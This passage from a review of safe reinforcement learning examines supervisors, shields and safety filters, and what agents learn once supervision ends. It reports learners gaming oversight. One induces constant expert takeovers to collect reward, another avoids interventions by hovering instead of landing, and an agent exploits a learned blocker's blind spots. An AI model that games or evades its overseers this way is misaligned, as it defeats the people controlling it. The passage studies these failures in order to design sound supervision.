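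Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by keeping the probability of an interruption below one and letting it rise towards one over time. For example, the probability at step $t$ can be $1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ and natural logarithms, about 7% of interruptions would still not happen at the millionth step. That is tolerable if the worst outcome is a wet robot, but if the interruptions are meant to stop a car from crashing, the proof requires that the car still crash sometimes.

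Storing the executed action keeps the learner from crediting the blocked action with the outcome of the action that replaced it. But if the supervisor blocks every unsafe action, the learner gets no experience of what those actions lead to.

### What happens when researchers remove the supervisor

Practical algorithms do not follow this theory closely. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of storing an overridden step in a simulated quadrotor task and averaged the results over five algorithms. When a program replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, storing the executed action gave lower rewards than storing the proposed one. This does not contradict the theorem about Q-learning, because some of the five algorithms should learn only from actions that their own policy chose. The program stayed on, so the comparison does not show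 how well the policies would have worked without it.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a more direct test. An agent controlled a snake that competed with another snake for apples. During training, some versions of the agent had a *shield*, a program that blocks moves when their estimated risk is too high. These versions did better during training than the one without a shield. But when the researchers ran the finished policies for 1,000 games without a shield, the agent trained without one did better than all the others. With the shield on, they all performed about equally well.

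A penalty of 100 points for each blocked move did not reverse this result. The researchers suggest that the penalised agents learned about moves that could lead to a collision, rather than the moves that immediately caused one. For those agents, missing experience is a more likely explanation than false credit, since they lost points for each blocked move, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

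A policy can also still benefit from interventions after they stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), researchers switched off a shield after 1,000 episodes, and the agent continued to do better than one that had never had a shield. Rewards in this task were rare, and the shield had helped the agent find them early. However, the agent still committed some safety violations without the shield, even when the researchers phased it out gradually. A supervisor can therefore help an agent learn a task without teaching it to stay safe.

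### Forgetting

The *Pong* experiments by Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent can fail even after it has experienced a danger and received the right penalty for it. They trained an agent with a human who blocked every catastrophe, then stopped the blocking and relied on penalties alone. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score their agents achieved, so entering the forbidden zone could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes seemed to level off above zero.

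To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent attempted catastrophes while HIRL's Blocker was still on. They considered two plausible explanations. The agent chose its actions at random, with probabilities set by its network, so it might occasionally pick a very unlikely one. Alternatively, continued learning might be damaging what the agent already knew. They tested both explanations by making the agent always choose its most probable action and by switching off learning. The table gives the attempted catastrophes per episode.

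| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

With normal training (top left), the agent attempted the forbidden move about once every 83 episodes. Switching off learning cut that rate to a quarter, and also removing the randomness brought it to zero. But removing the randomness while learning continued increased the rate, possibly because an agent without randomness will choose the forbidden move every time when learning temporarily makes it the most probable one.

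Saunders and colleagues attribute the failures to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty. The same weights produce its behaviour in every situation, so updates about the rest of the game can undo the avoidance. The agent then enters the zone again and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

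Freezing the policy when the supervisor leaves would prevent further forgetting. But with swings that large, a policy frozen at a bad moment would permanently keep a high probability of catastrophe. The zero in the table may therefore depend on which version of the network the researchers froze.

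## What reduces the failure, and should supervision ever end?

Freezing a policy does not help if it never learned to drive without the expert. EGPO is designed to prevent this dependence during training, mainly by limiting how often the expert has to step in.

### How EGPO discourages reliance

EGPO's switch executes the learner's proposed action if the expert policy would choose it with probability at least $\eta$, and otherwise the expert acts. The expert never takes over at $\eta = 0$ and does all the driving at $\eta = 1$. A higher threshold improves the guarantee against accidents during training but gives the learner less practice. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, test performance fell as the threshold rose above 0.05.

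The switch alone gives the learner a way to cheat. If the learner proposes dangerous actions all the time, the expert drives all the time, and the learner collects the reward for the expert's driving. EGPO therefore sets a limit on takeovers:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the expert is in control at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The limit $C$ was 20, for drives of up to 1,500 steps. The program enforces the limit with a penalty $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, for each predicted takeover step. The penalty rises when takeovers exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. Adjusting the penalty only by the accumulated excess made training unstable, so EGPO also uses the current excess and its rate of change. Fewer takeovers also tighten Xue and colleagues' bound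 on the gap between supervised and solo driving.

EGPO's remaining component is *conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning from data that another policy generated. In states where the expert took over, the program adds this term to the error it minimises:

$$w\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(s, a_{\text{learner}})] - \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a_{\text{expert}})]\big).$$

Because the weight $w$ is positive, minimising the term lowers the value of the learner's actions and raises the value of the expert's. This discourages the learner from taking a blocked action even if it has never seen what that action leads to.

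### Driving without the guardian

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO for about 200,000 steps and tested the learner without the guardian on 50 new road scenes. It completed 85% of its drives, compared with 86% for the expert. The next best method, conservative Q-learning trained on 250,000 steps of recorded expert driving, completed 72%. DAgger completed 66% and behavioural cloning 57%. The cloned policy had fewer collisions than EGPO's learner, but it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's learner.

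The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of EGPO | Success without the guardian |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85% |
| Without the conservative term | 80% |
| With no reward for driving | 79% |
| With a simpler rule for adjusting the price | 67% |
| With takeovers triggered by distance to cars and road edges | 57% |
| Without the limit on takeovers | 0% |

Without the limit, takeovers became very frequent in training, and the learner's own policy drove straight towards the edge of the road. This is a clear case of reliance, which the conservative term did not prevent. That term made a small difference overall, since the gap between 80% and 85% is within the variation between training runs.

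After a takeover, EGPO stores the expert's actions in the replay buffer, but Peng and colleagues do not say whether it also stores the learner's rejected proposal. If it records the takeover only with the expert's action, the value function that predicts takeovers will learn that the expert's action leads to them, even though the rejected proposal caused the takeover.

In the preliminary human test of EGPO, one expert supervised training on a single map. The learner succeeded on 90% of test drives after 15,000 training steps, only a small part of which were under human control. A standard safe reinforcement learning method needed 185,000 steps to do about as well, and a policy trained to imitate 15,000 steps of the expert's own driving never succeeded. This suggests that EGPO can work with a human supervisor, but a test with one person and one map cannot show how well it works with other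 supervisors or on unfamiliar roads.

### Avoiding takeovers is not the same as driving

EGPO's learner still succeeded on 79% of drives when it received no reward for driving, so avoiding takeovers and learning from the expert's actions were nearly enough to teach it to drive. But with EGPO's switch, the learner can hardly avoid takeovers without driving like the expert. A human instructor who steps in only near danger gives much less guidance, because the learner could avoid those interventions by staying parked.

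This is a problem for RLIF, a method that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its only reward is a penalty for each intervention, so the learner has no reason to do anything except avoid interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) worked out when that is enough. They compared the true reward of the best and worst policies among those that trigger as few interventions as possible. Only one policy remains if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but a huge number remain, many of them useless, if the supervisor stops only a single bad action in a single state.

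They show this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The supervisor intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF's policy stayed away.

Their remedy, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as a behavioural clone that performs the task imperfectly. It maximises

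$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes. The second term penalises the learner for departing from the prior policy, since $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. The weight $\omega$ is small (0.001 for the lander), so avoiding interventions comes first. The prior policy mostly decides between behaviours that avoid interventions equally well. A clone of a pilot who lands will favour landing over hovering.

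RIFT also tolerated late interventions, which are common with human supervisors. When the supervisor intervened immediately, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. With a delay of 32 steps, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. Pronovost and colleagues tested their own version of RLIF, which is RIFT with $\omega$ set to zero, so Luo and colleagues' original implementation might do better.

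RIFT needs a prior policy that contains information about the task. When the researchers used one that had learned only from interventions, RIFT barely changed its success rate of about 50%. All the supervisors were programs, and most decided when to intervene by consulting an optimal policy for the task. Training took 2.5 million steps, so at ten steps a second a person would have to watch for about 69 hours. RIFT handles the problem of vague interventions well, but Pronovost and colleagues have not shown that it works with human supervisors.

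### Corrections for places the car never reached

Good interventions keep the car out of situations it may need to handle later, so the training data lacks them. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use predictions to supply some of the missing data. Their program estimates where the car will go over the next second if it repeats its proposed action, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over, the program assumes that their correction would also be better than the learner's action in the next few predicted states. So if the supervisor steers left when the car is one position from the edge, the training data will also favour steering left at the edge, although the car never got there.

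The assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead the method looks, because the right correction now may be wrong half a second later. But looking only one or two steps ahead covers too few of the dangerous states. The researchers proved a bound on the learner's shortfall that includes both errors. In the driving experiments, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

With human supervisors, the learner succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control. In a separate test with a programmed expert, success fell from 81% to 42% when the researchers left out the predicted states and trained only on the expert's actual corrections. Training on the predicted states therefore seems to matter a great deal. But Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assume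 that the supervisor's corrections are always right, whereas many of the corrections in the Q-OIL study made things worse.

### A guarantee for driving alone

None of these methods guarantees that the learner will be safe once the supervisor leaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proved such a guarantee for a method called SAILR. SAILR uses a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting point but may be bad at the task. For a car, the backup policy might brake. The gate estimates how much the learner's proposed action would raise the risk of an accident if the backup policy drove from then on. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over.

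The learner's training data stops at that moment. It records the rejected action, a penalty of 1 and the end of the drive, even though the real car continues under the backup policy. So neither the rescue nor the bonus in Q-OIL can raise the value of the action that made the rescue necessary.

In the simplest case, with exact risk estimates and a threshold of zero, the guarantee is

$$F(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le F(\pi_{\text{backup}}) + \varepsilon.$$

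$F$ is the probability of an accident, with later accidents counting for less. $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. So a learner that solves the modified task perfectly and then acts alone is at least as safe as the backup policy.

The guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Rewards in this theory go up to 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the return can be as high as 100. A learner that falls short by 1 point would normally count as excellent, but it gets no guarantee because the bound on its accident probability is then at least 1. The learner may also perform worse than the best safe policy if that policy would often trigger the gate.

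The guarantee also requires that wherever the gate rejects an action, some other action is acceptable. Otherwise the learner may gain by entering a state in which every action triggers a takeover. For example, the reward a car earns by speeding towards an icy bend might outweigh a penalty of 1 at the bend.

This probably happened when Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. One gate predicted the height only one action ahead. The robot never broke the rule during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the gate. Policies trained with a gate that predicted several steps ahead were safe even without it. A perfect safety record in training is therefore little evidence that the learner will be safe alone, even when the method comes with a theorem, unless the gate meets the theorem's conditions.

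Ending the recorded drive at each intervention does not suit every method. When Pronovost and colleagues tried it with RIFT, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and stopped landing, even though they had set the penalty for interventions to zero. SAILR's learner also receives the task reward, so it is still trained to do the task.

### Weaning the learner

If supervision has to end, it can end gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* also tested removing the shield gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from one to zero. The table compares this with the sudden switch-off after 1,000 episodes, using the average number of safety violations in 5,000 episodes across six small grid-based tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding robots.

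| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

After the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent still broke the safety rules in about a tenth of episodes. Fading the shield out gradually reduced this to one in a thousand. During the fade, the agent sometimes carried out an unsafe action and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most of the damage. Part of the difference during learning is that the faded shield was on for longer.

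Fading gives the learner the experience it was missing, but allows some accidents. The researchers recommend removing a shield when it is too cautious and the states it forbids are unfortunate rather than critical. Twenty-seven collisions between simulated robots are acceptable in exchange for a better policy. If each violation could kill a pedestrian, the fading would have to happen in a simulator.

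A policy that can act alone is still worth having. Human supervision takes people's time, and some gates rely on planning that is too slow to run outside training. A policy without a shield is also simpler to analyse mathematically.

### Keeping the filter

The alternative is to keep the supervisor, as Saunders and colleagues did with HIRL's Blocker. Engineers call this kind of automatic supervisor a *safety filter*. Keeping one makes the learner's reliance on it much less of a problem, since the learner never has to act without it.

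The convergence proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a permanent filter need not hurt performance. The proof starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. An action is safe if it cannot take the system out of that set. A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, so the learner can still follow any safe policy, including the best one.

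The researchers tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One of their filters simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. This filter let through no violations in any of the five training runs on either task, and the final policies scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to judge whether states were safe. It let some violations through, though fewer than occurred without a filter.

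This approach depends heavily on the filter's quality, as the difference between the two filters shows. The first filter worked because a stationary car among fixed obstacles is safe. Stopping is not always safe on a motorway, and a drone in the air cannot safely switch off its motors. The standard way of computing an exact filter becomes impractical when more than about six numbers describe the system's state, so the researchers used learned approximations. The proof also assumes that the filter and the environment never change and that every drive starts in a safe state.

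The theorem supports permanently keeping a good automatic filter, but not a human supervisor, who may react late or inconsistently and so does not meet these conditions. It also does not cover a learned filter with blind spots, such as the *Road Runner* Blocker, whose errors the agent eventually found.

If the filter will stay on after training, the policy should train with it. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly push against the safety limits and be corrected, which produces jerky, inefficient movement known as *chattering*. *Safety Filtering While Training* tested this on a small real drone flying a set path with a filter on. A controller trained without the filter followed the path poorly, while one trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately.

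The same researchers also penalised the learner in proportion to the squared size of each correction. This makes a permanent filter less risky, because a policy that rarely needs correcting is less affected if the filter fails. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty never proposes an action that the filter would change. But training may not find that policy, so it is still worth testing the learner in a simulator with the filter switched off.
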